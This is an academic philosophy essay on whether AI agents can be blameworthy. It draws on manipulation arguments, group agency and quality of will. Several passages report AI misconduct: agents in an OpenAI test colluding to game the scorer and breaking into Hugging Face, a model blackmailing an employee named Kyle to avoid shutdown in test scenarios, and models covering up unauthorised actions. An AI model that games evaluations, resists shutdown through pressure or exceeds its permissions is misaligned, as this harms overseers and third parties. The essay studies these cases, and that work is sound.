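Derk Pereboom's *Living without Free Will* (2001) contains a series of cases in which Professor Plum kills Ms White for personal gain. In each, Plum wants to do it, approves of his own motives and can respond to reasons, including moral ones. Only the origin of his selfish reasoning changes:

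- In Case 1, neuroscientists produce it by directly manipulating his brain.
- In Case 2, neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to reason in ways that would lead to the murder.
- In Case 3, his family and community trained him rigorously to reason in these ways, before he was able to resist.
- In Case 4, he had an ordinary upbringing in a world where earlier events determine everything that happens.

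Pereboom thinks Plum is clearly not responsible in Case 1, and that no difference between one case and the next could make him responsible. Pereboom concludes that Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either, and that compatibilism is false. Michael McKenna starts instead from Case 4, where Plum seems to be an ordinary murderer and it is far from obvious that he is blameless. If the cases do not differ in any way that matters, it is not obvious that he is blameless in Case 1 either.

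Both conclusions apply to people and machines alike. If Pereboom is right, people in a deterministic world are no more responsible than a programmed robot, while if McKenna is right, the robot's programming need not excuse it. To excuse only the robot, someone would have to find a difference between Case 2 and the later cases that explains why early programming excuses Plum but equally effective early training does not.

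Mele describes a case that makes such a difference harder to find. A goddess, Diana, knows everything about the present state of a deterministic world, and assembles a fertilised egg so that the resulting man, Ernie, will perform a particular act 30 years later. She never interferes again. Ernie grows up, deliberates and acts just as he would have if the same egg had formed naturally. Some philosophers think Diana's plan means Ernie isn't responsible. But if an unplanned man with the same life would be cruel to do what Ernie does, it is hard to see why Diana's intentions would make Ernie any less cruel.

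### Present structure or past history

Frankfurt's 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" offers a way to tell which desires are a person's own without asking where they came from. People have desires about their desires. An unwilling addict craves a drug but wants the craving not to move him, so when he takes the drug, he acts against what he regards as his own will. A willing addict has the same craving and is glad to act on it. Frankfurt used the word "wanton" for a creature with no preference about which of its desires should move it.

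Frankfurt held that it makes no difference how a person came to have this structure. That implies that Sally is responsible for the murder if she wants her new cruelty to move her. Many philosophers take this as a reason to reject the account. Gary Watson also objected in 1975 that a desire about desires is still only a desire, so it is unclear why it should represent the agent any better than the craving does.

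On Frankfurt's account, a trained model could own its actions if it had preferences about its own motives and those preferences affected what it did. Suppose a customer-service agent has learned both to answer honestly and to close complaints quickly. If it simply acted on whichever tendency was stronger, it would be what Frankfurt calls a wanton. It would be more like a person if it could recognise that it was about to mislead a customer in order to close a complaint, reject that motive and change its answer. The agent's claim to value honesty would be poor evidence, because training may have rewarded it for saying so. Testers would need to find out whether the stated preference determined which tendency it acted on. If so, it would not matter to Frankfurt that developers had instilled that preference.

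Fischer and Ravizza hold that history does matter, because the process behind an act becomes the agent's own when the agent takes responsibility for it. The agent must see that its choices affect the world and accept that it is a fair target of praise and blame for them. It must also base these beliefs on evidence in an appropriate way. For example, a girl who pushes her brother sees him fall and cry, and her parents are angry with her. Over the years she comes to regard such anger as sometimes fair. Sally has never gone through this with the process that now produces her choices. If her manipulators had implanted the belief that she had, it would not rest on the right evidence.

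A model trained by reinforcement learning produces outputs that have effects, which might give it grounds for seeing itself as a cause. But a grader's score is not resentment or gratitude, and developers could train the same model to accept blame or to call itself a mere tool. If its view of itself depends only on which answer they rewarded, it has not taken responsibility in Fischer and Ravizza's sense. It might take responsibility later if it formed its view of itself from its dealings with people.

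This requirement has odd consequences. Someone persuaded by philosophical arguments that nobody deserves blame might stop being a responsible agent, and a company could exempt its software from responsibility by training it to deny that it was responsible. It seems better to treat an agent's view of itself as one sign that its actions are its own than as a necessary condition.

### Whether training is like upbringing

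During training, a program changes a model's weights without giving the model a chance to consider whether the change is good. That resembles manipulation, but much of a child's upbringing also shapes the child without giving them that chance. Toddlers, for example, pick up an accent or a fear of dogs without being persuaded to. But as children grow up, parents increasingly give reasons, and children argue back and sometimes reject what they have learned.

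Developers also have more control than parents over what they produce, because a company can train several versions of a model and discard those it dislikes. But their control is far from complete. According to *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), an AI system's goals emerge from its training, instructions and accumulated memories in ways that no human fully controls or observes. This weakens Courtenage's comparison, since a manipulator who gets a result he never wanted has only limited control over his victim.

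Still, values do not become the agent's own just because nobody controlled how they turned out. If a brain tumour had replaced Sally's values, nobody would have planned the change, but she would have much the same excuse. A more promising approach is to ask what the system can do with its values once it has them. A woman who grew up with her parents' prejudices can come to see that they are unfair and give them up for good. A language model might also recognise a bias when someone points it out and avoid it for the rest of the conversation. But its weights normally stay fixed, so a new conversation may begin with the same bias. If owning a value involves being able to revise it, a model may meet that condition only within a single conversation. That raises the question of what the agent is.

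### What to count as the agent

When a software agent deletes Ruth Adeyemi's records, there are several things that someone might hold responsible.

| Candidate | What it would be in this case | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model | The weights, which thousands of other customers also use | Blaming it would also implicate every harmless use of the same weights |
| The hardware | The chips that did the computing | One conversation can move between chips in different places |
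| The running instance | The model as it works through this particular record | It may stop existing when the task ends |
| The thread | The continuing record, whichever models work on it | A model that takes over halfway inherits acts it did not choose |
| The character | The helpful assistant that appears in many conversations | It may be a pattern of behaviour and not a thing that acts |
| The team | All the agents that worked on the database together | They may not be unified enough to count as one agent |

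*Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports David Chalmers's objections to identifying the individual with the model. A model is an abstract mathematical function and, unlike its instances, does not change during a conversation. The paper favours what it calls the virtual instance, the model as it runs on a single conversation, regardless of the hardware. This view has the strange consequence that a conversation involves more than one mind if the service switches models partway through. Suppose one model deletes Adeyemi's file, and the service passes the conversation to another, which reads the record and apologises. The individual that apologises is the one that deleted the file if individuals are threads, which continue across the switch, but not if they are virtual instances.

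*This Is So Claude!* (2026) observes that users who feel able to recognise Claude from its behaviour may know nothing about how models, instances and threads differ. They may well be right that a reply is typical of Claude, just as a museum visitor may be right that a painting is typical of a particular school, although a painter made it and not the school. If the character is stable enough, recognising it could support an opinion about how systems of that kind tend to behave, but it would not identify what did a particular act.

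The instance seems the best candidate for blame for a particular act. It had the evidence about Adeyemi's file in its record, and if any reasons were weighed, the instance weighed them. The model's weights are more relevant to why it tended to weigh reasons that way, and developers would change them to prevent a repeat.

To hold an agent responsible over time, people must know what acted, and that agent must still exist. An agent might be blameworthy for an act, but once it ceased to exist, nobody could ask it to explain itself, make amends or keep a promise to do better. Copying can also make it unclear which agent to hold responsible. If the company copied the agent's record after the deletion and continued it in two separate sessions, both would begin with a record of having deleted the file. Fining both would penalise one act twice, and fining only one would be arbitrary.

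The law faces this problem in practice. Arbel and colleagues imagine a homeowner in 2030 who accepts an AI system's offer to speed up the internet connection. The system makes 17 copies of itself, which work with agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and none admits authorising the connection. Arbel and colleagues distinguish thin identity, which ties each action to a human owner, from thick identity, which identifies lasting AI agents with coherent goals. They argue that the law will need both, because people cannot supervise everything their agents do, and a penalty deters an agent only if it sets back that agent's own goals.

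Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of legal company that humans would own and AI systems would run. It would hold money and computing power, and act only through a secure digital certificate. The systems in charge would have a reason to share control only with others that had the same goals, since doing otherwise could waste the company's resources. Companies that shared control with systems that had different goals would tend to go bankrupt, so those that survived would behave more like single agents. This might give the law something to fine, but it would not show that the company deserved blame. Arbel and colleagues say their argument is purely pragmatic and does not depend on AI systems being conscious.

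### When a group can be responsible

Human companies already raise the question of how many individuals could amount to one agent. Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents because they represent the world, have goals and act to bring the world into line with them. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, sets out their three further conditions for holding an agent responsible:

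- It faces a choice that matters morally.
- It can understand the options and has access to the evidence it needs to judge them.
- It has the control it needs to choose between them.

A group's judgement can differ from its members' judgements. Suppose three directors must decide whether to recall a heater, and company policy is to recall any product that has a fault and whose fault is dangerous.

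| | Does it have the fault? | Would the fault be dangerous? | Should we recall it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the two reasons and applies its policy, it will recall the heater, even though two of the three directors think it should not. Its decision is therefore not just a summary of what its members want, which is one reason to treat the board as an agent in its own right.

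In "Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence" (2021), List drew a parallel between such groups and AI systems. Both can have goals and act on information without being human. A company has no feelings of its own, yet people hold it responsible for polluting a river. Courtenage agrees that groups and AI systems initially seem to meet the conditions for responsibility in similar ways, but argues that the parallel fails because a company has human members, whose values do not come from the company's design and who can change its policies. A machine's users and developers can also change it, but they are not parts of it. This difference matters only if installed values rule out responsibility, which the manipulation cases do not establish.

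Dai has a different doubt, about control. A system might represent one option as morally better without being able to act on that judgement. The same doubt arises for groups of artificial agents, since some members may recognise a wrong but have no means of stopping it.

Some philosophers have suggested that a robot in a group with humans could be partly responsible for what the group does, even if it could not be responsible alone. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be partly responsible either. That seems right for blame, though the robot's part in causing the result may still matter to investigators.

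### The agents that organised themselves

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. The agents were supposed to work separately, but some found a way to message each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within days, and that about 700 joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. They were trying to cheat, mainly by learning how the test's automatic scorer worked.

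Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which they analysed largely with AI systems that were often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope and could remove confidential details. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* reports that the messages came from completely separate agents, though one investigator had wondered whether they all came from offshoots of a single agent.

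Blaming the trained model for the attack would be too crude. An unreleased OpenAI model was the main one involved, but Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the full report, attributed about 5% of the activity to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent also judged the attack malicious and decided to stay out of it. If it ran on the same weights as agents that joined in, blaming the weights would mean blaming that agent too.

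The agents also treated one another as distinct individuals. They took names, and agents with the same task introduced themselves as duplicates. After one accidentally posted in another's name, some began to sign important messages cryptographically. The agent that had set up the main message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The newcomer then organised much of the cheating. If these agents could be blamed at all, the newcomer would be like a manager who takes over a fraudulent scheme and expands it, and who is to blame for what she does with the scheme but not for starting it.

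In some ways, the group acted as a unit. Its members divided up the work and developed conventions for telling each other to wait or stop. When the agent in charge of a shared file stopped responding, another waited, announced a countdown and took over. The first agent later thanked it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. One of them wrote that its "gut" was against giving up its remaining time but "fairness" favoured going ahead. This reads like a conflict between a desire and a view about which motive to act on, as Frankfurt's account would require, though the other agents had also pressured it.

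Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes a sprawling hierarchy in which a "new boss" assigned jobs, but METR's estimates suggest a looser organization. The "new boss" sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active and was not a main coordinator of the break-in. Hundreds of agents seem to have switched to the attack because others reported that it was working, not because the group had decided on it. AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 25 cited an assignment from another agent as a reason, while 97 sought the scorer's code or information about it.

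In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose that a group counts as a collective agent if treating its joint behaviour as the rational pursuit of a goal successfully predicts what it does. The goal must also be informative, because an agent indifferent to every outcome would fit any behaviour. They apply this test to a learning system with two parts: an actor that chooses actions a critic will rate highly, and a critic that tries to rate them accurately. Neither part aims directly at the reward, but together they behave like a single agent that does.

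The goal of fooling the scorer predicts much of what the agents at OpenAI did, including the sudden shift to Hugging Face and some agents' willingness to sacrifice their own chances. It does not predict that agents would sometimes ignore requests to wait or overwrite each other's work. Like any purely behavioural test, this one would leave open whether blame was fitting even if its predictions succeeded.

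List and Pettit's conditions help with that question. The group's members faced a morally significant choice, and many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The group met the control condition least well. It could sometimes stop a member from acting. When one agent asked for permission to email a researcher about access to private data, another vetoed the email because it would amount to manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. But another agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, and METR describes no procedure, such as a vote by a company's board, by which the group as a whole could have called off the break-in.

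If there was blame to assign among the agents, most of it would therefore fall on individual instances. They could not excuse themselves by pointing to OpenAI as the source of their values in the way that Sally could point to her manipulators, because OpenAI had tried to keep the agents apart and did not want the attack. Most of them also could not claim that the group had forced them, since at least one agent refused. Whether OpenAI was at fault is a separate question.

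Nobody could have asked the leading agents to defend what they did. The 11 that an AI analysis identified as the most important coordinators of the attack had all stopped running by early on 12 July. The investigators could not question the main model either, because OpenAI had made it unavailable, even to its own researchers. If they had been able to start a new instance, it could have read the transcripts and offered an explanation, but it would have been explaining what another instance had done.

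## What an action shows about what the agent cares about

If an individual instance can be to blame for something, as some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face might have been, blame must respond to something about that instance. Many philosophers follow Strawson in thinking it responds to quality of will, which they often explain in terms of caring. Babila wanted to hurt you, while a friend who forgets your birthday out of indifference doesn't care enough about you. To apply this idea to a machine, we need a more exact account of what caring is.

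### Caring as wanting something for its own sake

Arpaly and Schroeder, in *In Praise of Desire* (2014), explain caring about something as desiring it intrinsically, or for its own sake. A father may want the chemist's to be open only because he wants his daughter to get well. His desire for her to get well is intrinsic, and it shows what he cares about.

On their definition, which Altehenger and colleagues adopt in a slightly simpler form, an agent is blameworthy for an act if one of these facts explains it:

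- The agent has an intrinsic desire for something wrong or bad.
- The agent lacks an intrinsic desire for something right or good.

The explanation must also show why the act made sense given what the agent wanted. For Arpaly and Schroeder, this means roughly that the act was the best way to satisfy the agent's intrinsic desires.

Lacking a desire for one part of morality is enough for blame if that lack explains the act. Suppose the right act is always the one that produces the most happiness. Then only someone who wants to maximise happiness wants everything that is right, but someone who wants to relieve suffering, tell the truth or avoid killing people wants part of it.

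Praise works similarly. *From duty for the right reasons* (2018) quotes their definition, under which a person is praiseworthy for a right act to the extent that it manifests an intrinsic desire for something right or good. The desire must be for what matters morally, not what the person merely thinks matters. An inquisitor who tortures heretics to save their souls may be devoted to doing right as he sees it, but he deserves no praise.

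Philosophers say that an act has moral worth when the agent deserves praise for doing the right thing. Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, separates this from whether the act was desirable. Two people may give to charity, one to make others happier and the other to pay less tax. Their gifts might do equal good, but the first donor deserves more praise. Similarly, we may be glad that Kant's shopkeeper charges a fair price, but if he only wants to make money, it is an accident that the profitable price is also fair.

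Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery, although he believes he ought to turn Jim in. According to a review of Arpaly's book *Unprincipled Virtue*, Arpaly thinks Huck deserves praise because he responds to the right reasons, even though he does not recognise them as moral. Sliwa (2016) argues instead in *Moral worth and moral knowledge* that a morally worthy act requires a concern for doing what is right and the knowledge that one is doing it. Huck lacks that knowledge. If Arpaly is right, a care robot could deserve praise for relieving a patient's pain just because it wanted the pain to stop. On Sliwa's view, it would also have to know that this was the right thing to do.

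### Travis and Tesber

Altehenger and colleagues apply the definition of blameworthiness to two taxi drivers. Travis is a human driver whose main goal at work is to make as much money as possible. He has learned that he earns more by driving fast and usually obeying the traffic rules, but that he can earn even more by breaking them when nobody is watching. One night, in a long, narrow lane, he sees a man lying in the road. He cannot drive round him, and stopping or turning back would take a lot of time. His passengers are deep in conversation and nobody else is around. Travis runs the man over.

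Tesber is a self-driving taxi that has the same goal and has learned the same lessons. It monitors its passengers and surroundings, detects the man, works out that running him over is the most efficient way to maximise profit, and runs him over too.

Most people would call Travis ruthless. Altehenger and colleagues argue that Tesber is also blameworthy:

1. An agent is blameworthy for a harmful act if the lack of an intrinsic desire for something good explains it.
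2. Systems like Tesber can have intrinsic desires.
3. Tesber has no intrinsic desire to avoid killing people, because on the road it wants only to maximise profit.
4. The lack of this desire explains why Tesber ran the man over.
5. So Tesber is blameworthy for running him over.

They mean this only in the attributability sense, so it is fitting to think badly of Tesber, but it does not follow that Tesber deserves punishment.

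The first premise is controversial because philosophers disagree about what caring is, even when they agree that blame responds to what an agent cares about. Shoemaker identifies caring with a disposition to have certain emotions, and Chandra Sripada ties it closely to judgements about what is worth doing. T. M. Scanlon, Smith and Talbert base quality of will on such judgements. Altehenger and colleagues set these views aside because they don't want to claim that machines have emotions or make such judgements. Someone who holds one of these views could therefore accept that Tesber has desires and still deny that it is blameworthy.

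### Whether Tesber wants anything

Altehenger and colleagues defend the second premise by considering four theories of desire. On the functionalist theory, an agent wants something if it tends to do whatever it believes will bring that thing about. Tesber tends to do whatever it represents as an efficient way to make money, and this tendency does not depend on a more basic one. One might object that Tesber's representations are not beliefs because they play no part in producing speech. Altehenger and colleagues reply that, by this standard, human infants, most animals and some people with severe aphasia would also lack beliefs.

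On the teleofunctionalist theory, a desire is a state whose function is to cause this sort of behaviour. Evolution or learning can give a state its function. Tesber did not evolve, but it has learned, and most teleofunctionalists accept that a designer can also give a state a function. Otherwise they would have to say that an android with the same behaviour and information processing as a human had no desires.

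On the phenomenological theory, wanting something means being disposed to feel pleasure or displeasure about it. Nobody knows which physical or functional properties produce feelings, so Altehenger and colleagues conclude only that we cannot rule out desires in machines. Anyone who accepts this theory should therefore suspend judgement about whether Tesber has desires, even though it may seem to lack them.

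Arpaly and Schroeder hold the reward theory, on which desire depends on learning. In one example, Louis is dancing with Ella. When she moves her left foot forward, he moves his right foot back, and she smiles. If the smile is at least slightly unexpected, his representation of it makes his brain more likely to release a learning signal. The signal strengthens the connection between seeing her step and making his own, so he is more likely to respond the same way next time. On the reward theory, Louis has an intrinsic desire for people to smile at him because his learning system responds to smiles in this way.

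In general, an agent intrinsically desires something if representing it makes the agent's reward system more likely to release a positive learning signal. A computer game character that learned from a player's approval would intrinsically desire approval. If Tesber learns in the same way when it represents that profits are high, it wants profit.

### Desire after training has ended

The reward theory is harder to apply to a language model. The model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so no learning signal changes how it will respond in future. Taken literally, the theory implies that a model with desires would lose them all when training stopped, even though it kept behaving as before. The functionalist and teleofunctionalist theories avoid this result, because the model keeps both its tendencies and whatever functions training gave them.

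A defender of the reward theory could reply that people do not lose their desires whenever they stop learning. If a drug blocked Louis's learning signal for an evening, he would presumably still want Ella to smile, because he would still have a system that normally responds to smiles. But a released model has no such system, since a separate program changed its weights and its developers have stopped running that program. The model is more like someone who has permanently lost his reward system but kept the habits it gave him. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that desires commonly cause impulses to act but are distinct from them, so on their theory the model might have the impulses without the desires.

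It is also unclear whether the model has the right kind of reward system during training. Louis's own representation of Ella's smile triggers his learning signal, but a language model's score often comes from a separate grader, and the model may not represent that score. If there is a reward system in the model's case, it may belong to the combination of model, grader and training program, and that combination isn't what later deletes a customer's records.

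These doubts do not apply to Tesber if it keeps learning from its own representations of profit. But they mean that the reward theory gives more support for blaming a robot that keeps learning than for blaming a language model with fixed weights. Such a model can adjust to feedback within a conversation, but under the theory this would count only if the adjustment worked through something like a reward signal.

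### When a missing desire explains an act

A rock that falls on a hiker also has no desire to avoid killing people. If lacking the desire were enough for blame, we would have to blame the rock. The fourth premise of the argument about Tesber avoids this by requiring the lack to explain the act.

Arpaly and Schroeder illustrate the requirement with a failed harvest. The crops failed because the rains did not come. They would also have survived if aliens had brought eternal life to every creature on Earth, but nobody would explain the failure by the aliens' absence, because their arrival, unlike rain, was not a realistic possibility. An absence can explain something only if the missing thing would have made a difference in what philosophers call a "nearby possible world", a situation fairly similar to the actual one.

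Altehenger and colleagues argue that Tesber could easily have had a desire to avoid killing people. Its designers might have given it one, or it might have learned one in a different environment. If the desire had been strong enough, Tesber would have stopped or turned round. The rock, by contrast, could not easily have had a desire to spare the hiker.

Altehenger and colleagues use the same idea to answer the objection that their view makes dogs and toddlers blameworthy. Dogs and toddlers are biologically unable to acquire a desire as sophisticated as the desire to avoid killing people, so the lack of that desire does not explain what they do. Altehenger and colleagues add that it would not be a disaster for their view if toddlers turned out to be blameworthy in the attributability sense.

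This condition excludes the rock, but it makes blame depend on facts that seem irrelevant. Suppose two taxis process information in exactly the same way, and each runs a man over. The makers of the first could have used a simple update to add a desire to avoid killing people, but the second has cheap hardware with no room for another goal. On this account, the missing desire explains only what the first taxi did, so spare memory would determine whether a taxi is ruthless or blameless, which is hard to believe.

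A better reason to distinguish Tesber from the rock is that Tesber, unlike the rock, compared its options. It gave weight to the delay and none to the man's life. This reason does not depend on how easily someone could have built Tesber differently, but we still need another reason to exempt toddlers, such as their poor understanding of death.

### A person or an obstacle

Another objection is that Tesber has no moral concepts. Semler, for example, holds that an agent without them cannot act wrongly. Arpaly's view of Huck suggests a reply. If Huck can deserve praise for helping Jim without thinking that it is right, then Tesber might deserve blame without having a concept of wrongness. It would be enough that Tesber represented the fact that running the man over would kill him, which is what made it wrong, and gave this fact no weight.

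That reply works only if Tesber does represent this fact. In the story, it detects a man, but a real driving system might register only a soft object 40 centimetres high. It would then be like a driver who runs over someone under a blanket, thinking the blanket is a heap of rags. Such a driver may be careless, but his act does not show indifference to the person's life, because he didn't know anyone was there. We therefore need evidence that a machine represented someone's interests before we call it indifferent to them.

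### Whose will the act expresses

One could object that running the man over expresses the will of the engineers who gave Tesber its goal, rather than Tesber's. This is close to Hakli and Mäkelä's argument that a robot cannot be responsible because people installed its values. Altehenger and colleagues reply that Travis might be ruthless because of a terrible childhood, or because neuroscientists manipulated him. Either history might make it unfair to punish him, but he would still be ruthless. Since calling someone ruthless is already a criticism, disapproving of him would still be fitting.

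If this is right, Tesber could be ruthless even though engineers gave it its goal. The engineers may also be at fault, but for something different. If they never considered that somebody might be lying in the road, they were careless, whereas Tesber detected the man and drove on. But the reply shows only that ruthlessness can have any origin. Whether Tesber is ruthless still depends on whether it has desires and represents the man as a person.

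Some people will find the conclusion so absurd that they reject one of the premises. Altehenger and colleagues respond that this would be interesting too, because either an attractive theory of blame or some very influential theories of desire would then be false.

### The comparison with psychopaths

Travis may sound like a psychopath, and people disagree about whether psychopaths are responsible for what they do. Altehenger and colleagues point out that Talbert, Watson and Shoemaker have argued that psychopaths can be blameworthy in the attributability sense. A man who cheats a widow out of her savings because he enjoys her distress is cruel, even if he has never been able to feel pity. But Watson and Shoemaker doubt that he is accountable, because he cannot properly understand the moral demands that resentment expresses.

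This comparison supports part of the case against Tesber. If a person who cannot feel sympathy can still be cruel, a machine's inability to feel it does not by itself exempt the machine from criticism.

However, a psychopath usually knows that other people suffer and judges that their suffering gives him no reason to hold back. Talbert's case for blaming psychopaths relies on their ability to make such judgements, which may express contempt for the victim. Altehenger and colleagues do not claim that Tesber can make such judgements. So we could think badly of the psychopath for his judgements without having the same grounds to think badly of Tesber.

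Psychopaths are also a problem for the condition about nearby possible worlds. A psychopath born with a brain that could never develop concern for others seems no more able to acquire the missing desire than a dog is, so on this condition his lack of concern would not explain what he did. If he wanted to hurt the widow, we could still blame him for that desire. But if he robbed her only for the money and didn't care what happened to her, we couldn't blame him for his indifference, which is what makes Travis seem ruthless. A defender could say that a world in which his brain developed normally is close enough to count, but would then have to explain why a world with similar changes to a dog's brain is too remote.

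### Concern for different groups

In *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, Babic and Johnson King (2023) argue that fairness depends on how much a decision-maker cares about people from one group compared with another, not on the outcomes for each group. They look for this concern in how the decision-maker treats its errors. A difference in concern shows in the decision thresholds the decision-maker applies to each group.

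Suppose a program estimates the probability *p* that a defendant will commit another crime if released. It can make two kinds of mistake: detaining someone who would not have reoffended, at a cost of *D*, or releasing someone who does, at a cost of *R*. Detaining the defendant has the lower expected cost when:

p × R > (1 − p) × D

This holds exactly when *p* is greater than D / (D + R). For people from the north of the city, the program sets *D* at 3 and *R* at 1, so it detains them only if *p* is above 0.75. For people from the south, it sets both at 1, so the threshold is 0.5. If a northerner and a southerner each have a 0.6 probability of reoffending, the program releases the northerner and detains the southerner, because it treats wrongly detaining a northerner as three times as bad as wrongly detaining a southerner.

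If the program used the same threshold for everyone, it might still detain more southerners because more of them were rated high-risk. On this view, the unequal outcome alone would not show that it cared less about southerners, though the estimates might be unfair for other reasons.

Babic and Johnson King do not rely on Arpaly and Schroeder's account of desire, and according to Altehenger and colleagues, they think it cannot apply to the programs that interest them. They also deny that these programs make evaluative judgements in the ordinary sense. But they think a program can tend to treat some things as more important than others, and that resentment and indignation can be appropriate responses to what that tendency reveals.

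A threshold gives limited information about concern because it depends only on the ratio of *D* to *R*. The threshold for northerners would also be 0.75 if *D* were 1 and *R* were one-third. If northerners' victims were mostly other northerners, the higher threshold might reflect a lack of concern for those victims instead of special concern for the defendants. Someone would need to know how much weight the program gave each mistake before deciding whom it had treated badly. If an official chose the two thresholds and the program only applied them, any lack of concern would be the official's.

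### Whether a model's concern carries over to new situations

Tesber's goal is clear because its inventors stipulated it, but language models are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) described their apparent personality traits as "highly fluid", citing Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose alter ego, Sydney, declared its love for users and threatened blackmail in 2023. *Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, from If Anyone Builds It, suggested that in mid-2025 it did not yet quite make sense to speak of a model's preferences, because its behaviour seemed to come from a tangle of context-dependent mechanisms.

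Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested which kinds of training carry over from one situation to another. In one fictional scenario, an AI agent learns from company emails that an employee called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair, and it can try to save itself by blackmailing him. In others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, several kinds of further training and measured how often it took the unethical option. The table shows approximate averages across the three kinds of scenario. A token is a word or part of a word.

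| Further training | Amount of text | Unethical option |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI declining similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also discusses its values | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More examples of an AI discussing its values | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | 1% |

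The last result is the most relevant to caring. In the advice examples, the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, yet the training changed how the model acted when it had tools and faced a dilemma itself. The quality of the advice also mattered, since the rate was 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment, while training directly on temptations like those in the test did not produce a similar improvement.

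Someone who cares about other people's privacy will usually advise a friend against blackmail and refuse to blackmail anyone himself. When a model trained to give such advice also refuses to commit blackmail, that is some evidence that training gave it a general concern, or at least something that works like one. The refusal is much weaker evidence if the model has only learned to refuse a familiar temptation.

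Another explanation is that the model learned to portray a better character. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. After training on a large set of these, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The researchers suggest that when safety training does not cover a situation, a model falls back on how its pretraining led it to expect an AI in a story to behave. Claude Sonnet 4 was much more likely to misbehave when the AI in one scenario had a name other than Claude. Even Opus 4.5, a later model, gave different answers depending on whether researchers asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think.

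*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the assistant as roughly like a character in a story that the model generates. The character's concern may still be real, since its choices can have real effects when other software carries them out. But if the concern depends on the character's name, it is not very robust. People may also behave worse under a false name, but they usually have a reason to, because they think nobody will catch them. Renaming the AI gives the model no new reason to blackmail Kyle.

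Good results on these tests do not guarantee good conduct elsewhere, and Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out situations in which Claude would still act harmfully. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey adds that Anthropic increasingly needs to look inside its models to anticipate how training will affect their conduct. Training can spread bad behaviour further than anyone intended. When OpenAI rewarded its model o3-mini for giving incorrect information or writing insecure code, the model began to misbehave in other areas too. Because narrow training can change a model's conduct broadly, or hardly change it outside the trained cases, developers cannot assume that they have given the model a lasting concern.

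An instance that exists for only one task need not have the same cares as every other instance. Travis would be ruthless when he ran the man over even if he had become ruthless only that morning. But the lack of concern must explain the act, and we can test this by changing details that should not matter. Suppose the agent that deleted Ruth Adeyemi's records would have deleted them whatever its name and however the company worded its instructions, and would have stopped only if the deletion no longer closed her complaint. If it also represented what she stood to lose, that would be good evidence of indifference. If a trivial change of wording would have saved her file, the wording would explain the deletion better than anything the agent cared about.

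## When blame and praise would be fitting

Suppose the agent that deleted Ruth Adeyemi's records really was indifferent to her. She could reasonably think badly of it, but she might also want to demand an explanation, get angry or see it punished. Whether the agent merits any of these responses is a separate question from whether they would do any good, and either can be true without the other. For example, if Adeyemi shouted at an agent that had already stopped running, her anger might fit what it did but achieve nothing.

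In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) allow that AI systems might be blameworthy even if there is no point in blaming them, and that blaming them might make sense even if they are never blameworthy.

### Asking a machine for its reasons

On David Shoemaker's account, an agent is answerable for an act if it could in principle say why it did that instead of something else. If Adeyemi asked an agent built on a language model why it deleted her file, it would almost certainly reply, but it is harder to say how well the reply would explain the deletion.

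Tigard (2021), in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, argues that machines can have part of answerability, the capacity to recognise a demand for an answer and respond to it. An elderly woman might ask her robotic assistant why the lights went down, and it could tell her that she sleeps better when it dims them at seven. A music app could tell a user that it recommended a band because a record label had paid it to. Neither user needs a technical account of how the system works. Tigard thinks such answers would help people understand the devices they live with. But Tigard does not think machines have reasons in the human sense, and accepts that answerable machines might be better at deceiving people.

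These answers are useful, but a designer could have written them in advance. Philosophers who understand blame as a kind of conversation expect more. Michael McKenna describes this conversation in three stages. Someone does something with a moral meaning, such as telling a cruel joke about a friend. The friend responds, perhaps with an angry message, calling on the joker to account for it. The joker can then offer an excuse, defend the joke or admit that it was wrong. Miranda Fricker also treats blame as communication, and thinks its purpose is to make the wrongdoer feel remorse. On both views, blame works properly only if its target can understand the complaint.

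Kropf (2026) argues in *Should Care Robots Answer?* that a care robot can be answerable without being accountable. Suppose a robot leads a group discussion in a care home and reveals private information about a resident, Tom. Tom can justifiably demand an explanation because the robot affected his interests, whether or not it meant to. People, too, have to answer for things they did not intend. If a robot bumps into a nurse and makes him spill a patient's hot coffee on her, she can ask him what happened, and he can explain that the robot pushed him.

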